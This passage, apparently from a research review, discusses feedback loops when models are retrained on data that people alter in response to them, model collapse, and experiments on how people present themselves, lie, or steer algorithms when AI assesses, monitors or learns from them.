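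Positive feedback above 1 makes the predictions explode. Say that three videos would hold viewers for 1, 2 and 3 minutes on quality alone, and that each predicted minute adds 2 more. The predictions for the weakest video, starting from zero, are then 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes. Hardt's remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty δf² to the loss for large predictions. Engineers usually regularize a model to stop it from fitting noise in the data. Here the penalty restrains the feedback, because it divides every update by 1 + δ. Retraining now converges whenever |β| is below 1 + δ, and it ends at

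αf*/(1 + δ − β)

With δ = 4, the predictions for the three videos settle at 0.33, 0.67 and 1 minute. Their order and proportions are right, but they are only a fifth of the actual watch times. Hardt therefore claims that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. For uses where only the ranking matters, Hardt proves that engineers can recover the ranking under positive feedback of any strength by rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. If clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, a measure of the remaining error in the predictions' proportions falls by a tenth per round, so reducing it by 90% takes about 22 rounds.

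How reassuring this is depends on the formula. If β differs between videos, the model can rank them in the wrong order. A video of quality 2 with a β of 0.5 settles at a prediction of 4, while a video of quality 3 with no feedback stays at 3. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that when feedback is just above the 2020 threshold, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model. Researchers don't expect to find a fast method for that problem. The hard cases in the proof confine the model's parameters to a limited range and let each parameter affect the data for the others, whereas Hardt's basic formula gives each prediction its own separate feedback.

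Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. The error-rate example converges without a regularization penalty, but adding one with δ = 0.2 moves its final value from 7 to 3.5.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by accepting a random mix of models instead of a single model. It proves that any "no-regret" method arrives at a stable mix. A method is no-regret if its average loss in the long run is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The predictions then look optimal in hindsight because the models have shaped the data to fit those predictions.

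### A constant distortion is also a stable signal

The error-rate example fits Hardt's formula exactly. The reports are 0.2 × 7 + 0.8h, so α is 0.2, β is 0.8, and the stable signal f* is 7. The formula gives a stable point of 1.4/0.2 = 7, as in the table.

The proof requires only that the stable signal f* not depend on the model, though Hardt's illustrations make f* sound like the truth by using the quality of a video or an item. The 7 errors the staff habitually admit to meet that requirement as well as the 10 they really make. Retraining removes the first model's influence but keeps everything people would have reported anyway, including any distortion that is the same under every version of the system, so convergence is not evidence that the reports are true.

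Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove a closely related result for models that learn from a growing mixture of human data and their own output. If the human data have a fixed bias, the models converge to the biased distribution at the same rate as they would converge to the true one without the bias. The paper considers bias from unrepresentative samples, but the proof does not depend on where the bias comes from, so it also applies when people hold back. The models can still converge to the true distribution if the bias in new data shrinks steadily from round to round, but retraining does not shrink it, so someone has to improve the sampling or correct the data.

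Hardt offers a test that looks as if it might. An engineer can work out the strength of the feedback from three successive models, without waiting for them to converge. In the case without a penalty, and for a single number,

β = (fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁)/(fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

because each change is β times the previous one. For the models 10, 9.4 and 8.92, this gives −0.48/−0.6 = 0.8. The stable part of the reports is then 9.4 − 0.8 × 10 = 1.4, and dividing by 1 − 0.8 gives the stable point. The supplier can skip years of retraining and go straight to 7, which is still the wrong answer.

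The calculation does recover the truth when the distortion varies with the model's output. Suppose staff hold back more when the displayed estimate is high, and report 10 minus 0.3 times that estimate. Starting from 10, the model goes to 7, then 7.9, and eventually settles at about 7.7. The first three values give β = 0.9/−3 = −0.3, and the stable part is 7 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, the true figure. But the calculation cannot remove a distortion that people apply whatever the system predicts, such as a general reluctance to put mistakes in writing at a company that reads their messages.

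The test also assumes that nothing else changes between versions. If the staff become more nervous after the first retraining and will now admit to only 6 errors, the third model is 8.72 instead of 8.92. The formula then gives a β of 1.13, which suggests runaway feedback where none exists. Hardt acknowledges that a single history of retrained models is not enough to separate feedback from drift without further assumptions. Drift may also come from outside, for example when the company starts selling a new kind of policy. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies this mixture of causes and when repeated retraining can keep up with the resulting changes.

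The ranking can also become wrong if some people underreport their errors more than others. Suppose one team makes 10 errors and admits to 5, while another makes 8 and admits to 7. After enough retraining, the model will rate the second, more candid team as more error-prone. If managers act on the ranking, they will give that team a reason to admit fewer errors.

### Model collapse

The best-known pessimistic prediction about retraining is model collapse, which can happen when generative models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that language models trained on their own output produce less and less varied text, which eventually stops resembling the original data.

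*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match those rolls, the new die can never land on 2, no matter how often they repeat the process. Any given number has about a 16% chance of not appearing in ten rolls, and rare events are even easier to miss. If one message in 1,000 mentions a suspicion of fraud, a random sample of 1,000 messages has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

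Unlike the insurer's process, this one doesn't require anyone to react to anything, because the data come from the model itself and the damage comes from sampling errors that build up. People who respond to monitoring can distort even an unlimited sample. A supplier that wrote artificial staff messages to pad its training set could have both problems.

According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), researchers agree that collapse is unavoidable when models learn only from synthetic data, and that real data helps. They disagree about how much real data is enough. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero, and that it tends to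 be worse in larger models.

Part of this dispute is about what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the word for error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for a model doing worse than it would have done on real data alone. A mixture can easily avoid collapse under one definition but not the other. *Position* (2025) adds that some conditions in this literature are sufficient for avoiding collapse but not necessary, so failing to meet them doesn't make collapse certain. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concluded that more human data is needed than earlier work implied, and that small fixed shares may be too little.

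Hardt applies the stable-signal argument to this problem too, with real data as the stable signal and synthetic data as the feedback. If 80% of each new training set comes from the latest model and 20% is new real data, the error shrinks by a fifth per round, leaving about 11% of the original error after ten rounds. The error shrinks more slowly if developers keep all their old data, because the early models' output stays in the training set. It then falls roughly in proportion to t^(−0.2), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds.

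These calculations assume unlimited data in every round, which rules out the sampling errors that cause collapse. In Hardt's model, a system that learns only from its own output stays as it is. The theorem therefore shows that feedback alone need not ruin a model, but it does not contradict Shumailov and colleagues. Wang and colleagues give a fuller answer by proving that, even with limited samples, models converge to the truth when enough real data keep arriving. When the learning method is not the limiting factor, their exponent is the same as Hardt's: the share of real data in each round.

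Both replies assume that the real data are right. At a monitored company, the messages people write are the distorted data, and collecting more of them brings the model closer to 7. *Strong Model Collapse* defines synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from the real one, so a guarded message from a human handler counts as synthetic.

### Small samples and missing messages

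When people react to a model's predictions, testing it on a limited sample can also give a misleading picture of how well it will work for everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem when predictions change the behavior of both the sample and the wider population. In its example, a navigation company tries out a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers trust the forecasts and behave in ways that make them come true, while the other drivers behave in ways that make them false. The model then performs very well in the trial but fails after release.

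Rodemann and colleagues prove that the more a model changes the data it learns from, the weaker the guarantee that it will work elsewhere. They illustrate this with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, the details of 1,816 of them (about 3%) had changed. They calculated with 95% confidence that a model refitted to these data would do worse on the wider population than on its own sample by at most 0.3 units of loss. Ordinary sampling error accounted for 0.01 of this, and the changes in people's data for the other 0.29. These figures are upper limits, so the actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller.

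When engineers don't know how people react to a model, the first model has the best guarantee, because they fitted it before anyone had reacted to it. Later data are still useful for measuring how many people respond. This gives the insurer a reason to keep the messages that predate the system, even after they start to look out of date.

Hardt's theorem allows a model to change how often each kind of message appears by any amount. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for each kind depends only on its average outcome, not on how common it is. The theorem therefore covers some forms of silence. If handlers write half as many messages about garages, but those messages are as likely as before to point to a real problem, the model can learn the same prediction from fewer examples. If they hold back mainly the serious cases, the average outcome changes, and the model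 learns that messages about garages are fairly harmless. If they stop writing about garages altogether, they violate Hardt's one condition on these frequencies, that no kind of message may disappear. The model then has no average to learn, and the theorem no longer determines what score it will give the next handler who puts such a suspicion in writing.

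## Experiments on people judged or monitored by AI

The theory of retraining takes people's reactions as given. Experimenters have measured some of these reactions, usually by telling one group that an AI will assess them and another that a person will. This design shows how the effects of AI and human assessment differ. Measuring how assessment itself affects people's answers also requires a group that nobody assesses, and few of the experiments have one.

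### Applicants who expect an AI to assess them

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. The paper calls this the AI assessment effect.

Their pilot study took place on Upwork, a website where firms hire freelancers. They advertised two identical jobs for an event planner, one with an AI assessing the applications and one with a human recruiter. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 people in the final sample averaged 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the recruiter. This is weak evidence by itself, because the AI job may have attracted more analytical people. The researchers invited 1,861 freelancers but could not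 guarantee random assignment, and only 354 applied. The form also asked applicants to describe themselves in a way that would "convince" the assessor, which probably encouraged them to tailor their answers.

Study 1 addressed the problem of who applies. The researchers asked 513 people online to imagine applying to a fictitious college, and told them at random that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They didn't describe the task, so participants had no reason to think it called for logic more than intuition. On 7-point scales, the AI group rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 vs. 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 vs. 4.82) than the group assessed by a person.

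Study 3 added a baseline group that was told nothing about an assessment. Participants rated how analytically they approach tasks, and the average was 5.42 in the baseline group, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor. The AI assessor therefore moved answers more than twice as far from the baseline as the human assessor did. The study is better evidence that AI assessment changes answers than that it makes them less accurate. Goergen and colleagues treat the baseline as an approximation of the truth, but people can also flatter or misjudge themselves when nobody is assessing them.

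At least four days later, 1,138 of the participants answered again, some for a different assessor. Those who faced both kinds averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human. If an employer hired only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job with an AI assessor but not with a human one. The cutoff is arbitrary, although others produced similar patterns. Some people would have crossed it by chance, since few people answer a questionnaire the same way twice. Chance does not explain the whole difference, because answers changed more between sittings when the assessor changed than when it stayed the same.

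In Study 4, people stood to gain a place in a research pool. The 1,789 applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like them. If someone favours neither kind, the positions of the four analytical attributes add up to 18. The median total was 18 for applicants who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, so the second group ranked analytical attributes higher.

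The effect was stronger among younger people in Study 2, whose 1,166 participants were chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. AI assessment would therefore push younger applicants up a ranking on this trait, whereas an employer could still rank applicants correctly if everyone exaggerated by the same amount.

### Beliefs about what AI rewards

Participants in Study 1 thought the AI prioritized analytical traits much more than the human did (5.79 versus 4.19 on a 7-point scale). Those who believed this more strongly also reported taking a more analytical approach.

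Two further studies tested whether changing the belief would change behaviour. In the first, with 2,321 participants, one group had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong before they ranked their attributes. Their median total was 20, the same as for people with a human assessor, while the ordinary AI group had a median of 18. In the second, with 2,370 participants, the researchers told one group that it was a mistake to think algorithms can't process emotion and intuition. This group presented itself as slightly less analytical than people with a human assessor (21 against 20). The writing tasks led some participants to drop out. In the first study, 196 people left the group that had to write, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, and those who stayed may have been more open to changing their minds.

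Goergen and colleagues gave participants no scoring rule, so they relied on a common, possibly false belief about machines. An employer's data could therefore shift with public opinion about AI, even if the employer does not change its model.

Adding a human to the process only partly removes the effect. In Study 6, some of the 2,330 participants expected an AI to screen them and a person to make the final decision. Their median total was 19, compared with 18 in the AI-only group and 20 in the human-only group.

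Job applicants may adjust their behaviour for AI even when nobody has mentioned it to them. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played assessment games made by the recruitment company Equalture. The company had not told them who assessed the games, but on average they suspected that an algorithm did most of the assessment. Applicants with stronger suspicions reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the correlation was only 0.12.

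The same team replicated the basic effect in four more studies with 1,424 participants. In job interviews, however, Goergen and colleagues cite work by Suen and Hung, who found that AI can increase or decrease faking, depending on the interface and how the AI is combined with human interviewers.

### Captions written for a human or for ChatGPT

In November 2024, Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 people in the United States to describe 20 photographs of everyday scenes in 150 to 400 characters each (*When an AI Judges Your Work*, 2026). About half expected a graduate student to grade their captions, and the rest expected ChatGPT to do it. Everyone knew the grader would look for interesting, effortful and accurate captions. Each caption ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned an extra dollar. The number of bonuses was fixed, so a lenient grader could not make them easier for one group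 to earn.

Whoever the participants expected, both ChatGPT and human graders scored every caption out of 9.

| Average per caption | Written for a human | Written for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time spent | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Score from human graders | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Score from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |

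The human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, but only because they liked long captions. An extra 100 characters added about 1 point to the score they gave. The ChatGPT group's captions were 22 characters longer than the other group's, so they should have scored about 0.22 points higher, but they scored only 0.10 higher. At a given length, captions written for ChatGPT scored lower with both kinds of grader, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation depending on the measure.

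Comparing captions of equal length may be misleading, because the expected grader also affected how much people wrote. A 250-character caption may be typical of one group and unusually long for the other, so captions of equal length may come from different kinds of writers. When Almog and colleagues looked separately at captions with and without pasted text, the human graders' scores no longer differed significantly between the groups. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people wrote longer captions for ChatGPT than that they wrote worse ones.

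The researchers took pasting as a sign that someone had used an outside tool, such as ChatGPT itself, which they had not forbidden. The difference in pasting also depends on a small number of people. Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds and produced more than 70% of all the pasted captions.

At the end, Almog and colleagues asked whether participants had used a tool like ChatGPT to help them write, and 13 of the 208 said yes. They then offered participants a dollar for correctly predicting whether AI-detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-generated. Twenty-nine predicted that it would, including 19 who had just denied using such a tool. The 29 included half of the 26 heavy pasters, as well as 13 people who had never pasted anything. Some of the 19 had probably been hiding their use of AI. Others may have written every word themselves and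 expected the software to make a mistake, so the paid question doesn't show exactly how many people lied on the unpaid one.

Companies also pay people to write captions as training data for AI models. If AI graders have the same effect on that work, the models will learn from longer captions and from more captions written with AI. Companies still have a strong financial reason to use AI graders. Grading every caption in the experiment with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of programming. The three graduate students who did the same work took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

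### Effort and resistance under surveillance

Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared AI and human surveillance in four studies, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. In two of the studies, students on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was really an ordinary Zoom account. After three minutes, both groups received a message saying they were not producing enough ideas. They then worked alone on a second task.

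In the first of these studies, with 157 students, those under AI surveillance averaged 6.07 ideas on their own, while those under human surveillance averaged 8.37. When the researchers invited feedback, 30.9% of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 6.6% of the human group. But the conditions also differed in that the human assistant came and went and spoke to the students, while the AI feed stayed on the call and sent a written message. The gaps were smaller in a second study, with 117 students, that removed these differences. The AI group averaged 6.18 ideas and the human group 7.74, and 11.7% of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with nobody in the human group.

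Schlund and Zitek interpret the lower output as resistance by people who felt they had lost autonomy. But a statistical analysis linked the loss of autonomy only to the criticism, not to the number of ideas. Stress is another possible explanation, and one student wrote that the AI's message made the situation "more stressful and less creative". Neither study had an unmonitored group, so they can't show whether the human monitor helped or merely did less damage.

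AI monitoring led the students to complain more instead of staying silent. But they were giving feedback to researchers and had little to lose by being blunt, whereas the insurer's handler would be complaining to the company that scores her.

In the first of the other two studies, 107 people recalled being under surveillance by AI and by humans. They reported a stronger desire to resist the AI, on a scale that included trying to "game" it. In the last study, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They expected less autonomy under AI surveillance than under human surveillance if the purpose was to evaluate them, but not if it was to help them improve.

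### Lying to a person or to a machine

None of these experiments can show how many people lied about themselves or their work, because the researchers did not know how analytical an applicant really was or how many ideas a student could have produced. Economists avoid this problem by asking people to report the results of coin tosses, dice rolls or card draws. The researchers may not see each person's result, but they know how often each result should come up, so they can estimate how much a group is lying.

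Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times in private and paid them 2 Swiss francs for each success they reported. Honest reports should contain about 50% successes. If a group reports a share p, and nobody lies to their own disadvantage, the share of unsuccessful tosses that the group misreports is

2p − 1

Students who reported to the experimenter in a voice call misreported 7.6% of their unsuccessful tosses, while those who filled in an online form misreported 23.4%. The rate was 11.8% in a text chat with the experimenter and 20.2% with an automated phone system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. Misreporting depended mainly on whether a person was present, since a human-sounding voice had little effect.

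Students also lied more boldly to machines. If everyone were honest, only 5.5% would report eight or more successes in ten tosses. Of the students who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. The researchers suggest that people worry less about looking dishonest when no person is listening.

Cohn and colleagues repeated the call and the online form with new students a year later and got almost identical results. They registered the study in 2018, several years after collecting the data, so the registration can't show which analyses they had planned in advance. Two earlier experiments by other teams found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer, but those experiments changed the voice and the human presence at the same time. A related claim is that even a picture of watching eyes makes people behave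 better, but several later studies failed to replicate the effect.

The machines in the Zurich experiment, a web form and a recorded voice, did not use AI and could not check a coin toss. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) cite a newer experiment by Biener and Waeber in which people reported more honestly to a human than to a chatbot. Protte and Mir Djawadi's own experiment added an audit. In their laboratory at Paderborn University, 170 students each drew a numbered card and privately reported the number. One winner per session received €15 times the reported number, unless an audit by the experimenter or a simple computer program led to a penalty. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards showed a 2, so the researchers could identify nearly every lie.

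A winner who had drawn a 2 would receive €30 for reporting it truthfully. Reporting a 6 instead gave a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of a penalty that left €15, for an average of €60. If people cared only about average winnings, as in the best-response model, everyone would have reported a 6. But among students who knew the audit rules, about half were honest and only about one in nine reported a 6. Whether a human or a machine did the audit made little difference.

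The result changed when the researchers kept the same rules secret. With a machine auditor, 47.4% of students reported a 6, compared with 20.9% with a human auditor. Liars also exaggerated more when a machine did the audit, by an average of 3.73 instead of 3.06, though this compares only 22 liars with 17. More students lied at all with the machine (57.9% against 39.5%), but that difference could be due to chance. The insurer's staff face the same combination that produced the biggest lies, a machine with hidden rules.

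People may also choose the channel that makes lying easier. In a second experiment, Cohn and colleagues let 380 students choose between a call and an online form for their next set of coin tosses. Students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had reported in the first round. A company that offers both channels may therefore collect less honest data through the automated one, partly because less honest people choose it.

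### Does monitoring itself make people more or less honest?

*Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) argues that monitoring can encourage the misconduct it is meant to prevent. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) describes two studies by the same researchers. In the first, a study of 100 employees, those who were monitored were much more likely to take unapproved breaks, damage property and work slowly on purpose. This is only a correlation, and employers may also install monitoring because their staff already misbehave. In the second, an experiment with 200 US employees, those who knew they were under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat on a series of tasks than those who had heard nothing about monitoring.

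The researchers think this happens because monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and leave that responsibility to the people watching them. According to Advisory Board (2022), they think employers can reduce this risk by treating staff fairly. The surveillance was electronic but did not involve AI, so the studies offer only indirect evidence about AI monitoring.

A much larger experiment found the opposite. NUS Business School (2025), at the National University of Singapore, reports that 34,543 people in nine countries played a die-rolling game with better rewards for higher rolls. People who rolled in private exaggerated their results in every country. Other participants could choose to roll on a platform where the researchers might observe them. More than 85% chose the platform, and this condition produced significantly less exaggeration. Leong Ching, who led the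 study, told the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) that nobody had watched the rolls.

However, people who planned to lie could have declined to be observed. When asked about this, Leong accepted that it might have happened but pointed to the large majority who chose the platform. A fair test has to compare everyone who had the choice with everyone who did not, because looking only at those who accepted would mix the effect of monitoring with differences between people who agree to it and people who don't. *A Perspective on Research on Dishonesty* describes an earlier experiment with compulsory checks, voluntary checks and no checks. The researchers who ran it concluded that opting out led to more dishonesty.

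People who agree to be watched are not necessarily honest. In the *Honest Lies* experiment, 95% of participants were willing to give up money to look honest, but only 44% showed a preference for honesty itself. Once people had made themselves look honest, they cheated as much as they could.

The choice may work partly by removing temptation. In *Commitment To Honesty*, Ojima and Ikeda (2025) gave players of an online rock-paper-scissors game an option that made cheating impossible. Offering the option reduced cheating by about 64%. They attribute this more to easier self-control than to a feeling of being observed. The benefit faded over time as some players got into the habit of declining it.

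These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of AI monitoring depends on what it replaces. Machines seem to restrain people less than human observers do, but they may still restrain them more than having no observer. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that seemed aware of the situation than when they were alone, even when it could not intervene. The kind of report also matters. The Singapore platform could record the die roll itself, and reporting a roll honestly could not get anyone into trouble, so the game was more like the handler's expenses claims than her message about the garage.

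### Which designs measure dishonesty

To measure dishonesty, researchers need to know the truth, at least on average. Otherwise they can tell that people changed their behaviour, but not whether anyone tried to deceive.

| Experiment | What researchers could compare reports with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Protte and Mir Djawadi | The cards people drew, nearly all known | Individual lies |
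| Cohn and colleagues | The success rate of a fair coin | Lying across a group |
| NUS Business School | The average roll of a fair die | Lying across a group |
| Goergen and colleagues | Other people's or earlier self-descriptions | Self-presentation |
| Almog and colleagues | Captions written for the other grader | Effort, quality and use of tools |
| Schlund and Zitek | Output and comments under the other monitor | Effort and resistance |

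The experiment by Thiel and colleagues also measured cheating, while their survey covered a broader mix of misconduct, including slow work and unapproved breaks.

An applicant who stresses logic to an AI and empathy to a recruiter may be telling the truth both times, so the AI assessment effect shouldn't be called lying, although some participants may have lied. But for a model trained on the applications, the 0.43-point shift from the unassessed baseline can matter as much as an outright lie.

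In the games that do measure lying, participants lied to win money, and telling the truth meant at worst a smaller prize. Being frank is risky for the insurer's handler, but none of the games made it so.

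## What people do when they know their behaviour trains a model

People who expect a score try to influence it, but those who know that a model will learn from their behaviour may want to influence the next model instead. The insurer's handler might describe overcharging more plainly than usual so that the next version learns to recognise it. Or she might keep her methods out of her messages because she fears that a model trained on them could do her job. She could have either motive even if nobody scored her.

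### Training an AI in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. Researchers therefore use the game to study how much people will give up for fairness.

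Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game to test whether people choose differently when an AI is learning from them. Participants played 24 rounds as responders, half with a human proposer and half with an AI, and received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. One group heard that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, while a control group heard nothing about training. In the first experiment, with 213 people, the training group rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did. The two groups treated fair offers alike.

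These participants may have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. The second experiment, with about 335 people, therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group.

However, participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. Their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could reduce it by at most 15 cents. If all six amounts came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up an average of 5 cents. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if more money were involved. The training group also saw a picture of a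 webcam in every round, next to a reminder that the offer was training an AI. The control group saw no webcam, so feeling watched may explain some of the difference.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People rejected unfair offers more often when they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it themselves. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI before still behaved differently from those who had not.

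Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, though some participants may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. In either case, a company can't find out how people behave when they aren't training a model just by telling them that it has stopped using their data.

### Whether the change is deliberate

The first experiments don't show whether participants were thinking about how their choices would train the AI. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

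Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated the two explanations by changing what the AI would learn. In three experiments, the AI was to play the responder in a later session, when participants would make offers to it. A participant who calculated carefully and wanted only money would accept every unfair offer, both to earn money immediately and to teach the AI to accept their own stingy offers later. Participants training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition more than deliberation.

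This is good evidence against self-interested calculation, but it doesn't rule out deliberation about things other than money. A participant might decide, after some thought, that an AI ought to refuse unfair offers, and accept the loss. Whether or not participants deliberated in this way, the best-response model would predict the wrong choices here, because it assumes that people work out what pays best.

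For their behaviour to change, people also need to take in that they are training something. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants decide whether their choices could train an AI and whether to read about how it would use them. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the details. Those who agreed without reading played like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the details rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, people spent about as long reading long explanations as short ones, and both changed their behaviour by about the same amount.

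Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure changes the data only when people engage with it. But people chose whether to read the notice, and those who are curious about what an AI will do with their choices may also care more about fairness. Either way, a company that asks for consent collects a mixture of ordinary behaviour and behaviour meant for the model. It could not separate the two without recording who read the notice.

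### Teaching and dishonesty

A rejection in these experiments can be a misreport by the definition used earlier, because the person might have accepted the same offer if no AI had been learning from it. But calling it dishonest would be a stretch. A parent who waits for the green light on an empty street because a child is watching is demonstrating what they want the child to do, not lying about how they usually cross.

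Problems arise when a developer treats a demonstration as a record of ordinary behaviour. Suppose people would normally accept 60% of $3 offers but accept only 40% while training an AI. The 40% figure is wrong for a developer who wants to predict what people will accept, but it may be the better answer for one who wants to know how people think an AI should respond. The clicks are the same in both cases, so the data don't indicate whether participants thought they were being asked what they would accept or how an AI should respond.

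People can also teach an AI things that its developer doesn't want. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount that users set out to make it racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours. They add that even people who mean well may disagree about what is fair when they train a system, for example one that helps decide which patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors might also train a medical AI to agree with their own diagnoses, which would make it less useful for catching their mistakes.

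### Steering a music player

The responders in the ultimatum game didn't know how the AI would learn from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when they are told. They use "strategization" to mean changing one's behaviour to influence what an algorithm will recommend later.

In their model, a naive user responds to each song in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. A strategic user chooses responses that maximize expected enjoyment over the whole series of songs:

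E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

Here Zₜ is song number t, Bₜ is the user's response to it, and U is the user's enjoyment. Later songs depend on earlier responses, or the user believes they do. Suppose a listener would get 3 units of enjoyment from an embarrassing pop song, but expects that playing it will lead the platform to play five more like it, each 1 unit less enjoyable than the song it replaces. She would gain 3 units and lose 5, so she skips a song she likes. A platform that assumes she is responding only to the current song will infer that she dislikes it.

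Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. They told the other half that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical tastes, without mentioning recommendations, so this group had less reason to steer the algorithm. Everyone listened as they normally would in a warm-up session, then read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The researchers controlled the recommendations, so the descriptions could not affect the results by changing which songs people were given.

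Participants who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who read that it relied mainly on listening time. The descriptions also affected how much listening times varied from song to song. Mentioning the buttons may have reminded people to press them, which could account for part of the 1.9-fold difference. But a reminder would not explain why, as Cen and colleagues reply, people who expected recommendations behaved differently on almost every measure from people who didn't.

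Most of the extra clicks on "like" may have been sincere, from people who would otherwise have enjoyed the song and done nothing. But the number of likes still depends on what people believe about the algorithm as well as on the music. If users usually press the buttons 10 times an hour and then read that the buttons matter most to the algorithm, the platform might record 19 presses an hour even though no one's taste has changed.

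In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they tried to manipulate their recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too much of it, browsed in private mode, or kept separate accounts for different moods. Many others said they didn't want to manipulate their recommendations.

Most of these people want the algorithm to learn their preferences correctly, unlike an applicant who games a lending model, but their behaviour can still mislead it. When a listener skips a song, the platform can't easily distinguish dislike from an attempt to manage future recommendations. Users' choices also depend on which algorithm they think they are using, so the data may be a poor guide to how they would behave under a new one.

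### Workers who withhold what they know

Workers have a stronger reason to influence the next model, because it may compete with them. Cullen, Li and Li tested whether people become less willing to share what they know when they learn that AI can be trained on it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes the March 2026 version of their working paper, which reports a study of 971 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Half watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half watched a similar video that left this out. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for permission to use the survey data they had already provided. In the informed group, 41% refused, compared with 25% in the other group. The informed group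 was also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay.

Unlike stating an intention, refusing the bonus cost people money. Many participants earn income from surveys, so some may have refused for fear that an AI trained on their answers would replace them. The video may also have convinced some people that their data were worth more than $10, or that selling them threatened their privacy. Refusals leave gaps in the training data but don't make the remaining answers false.

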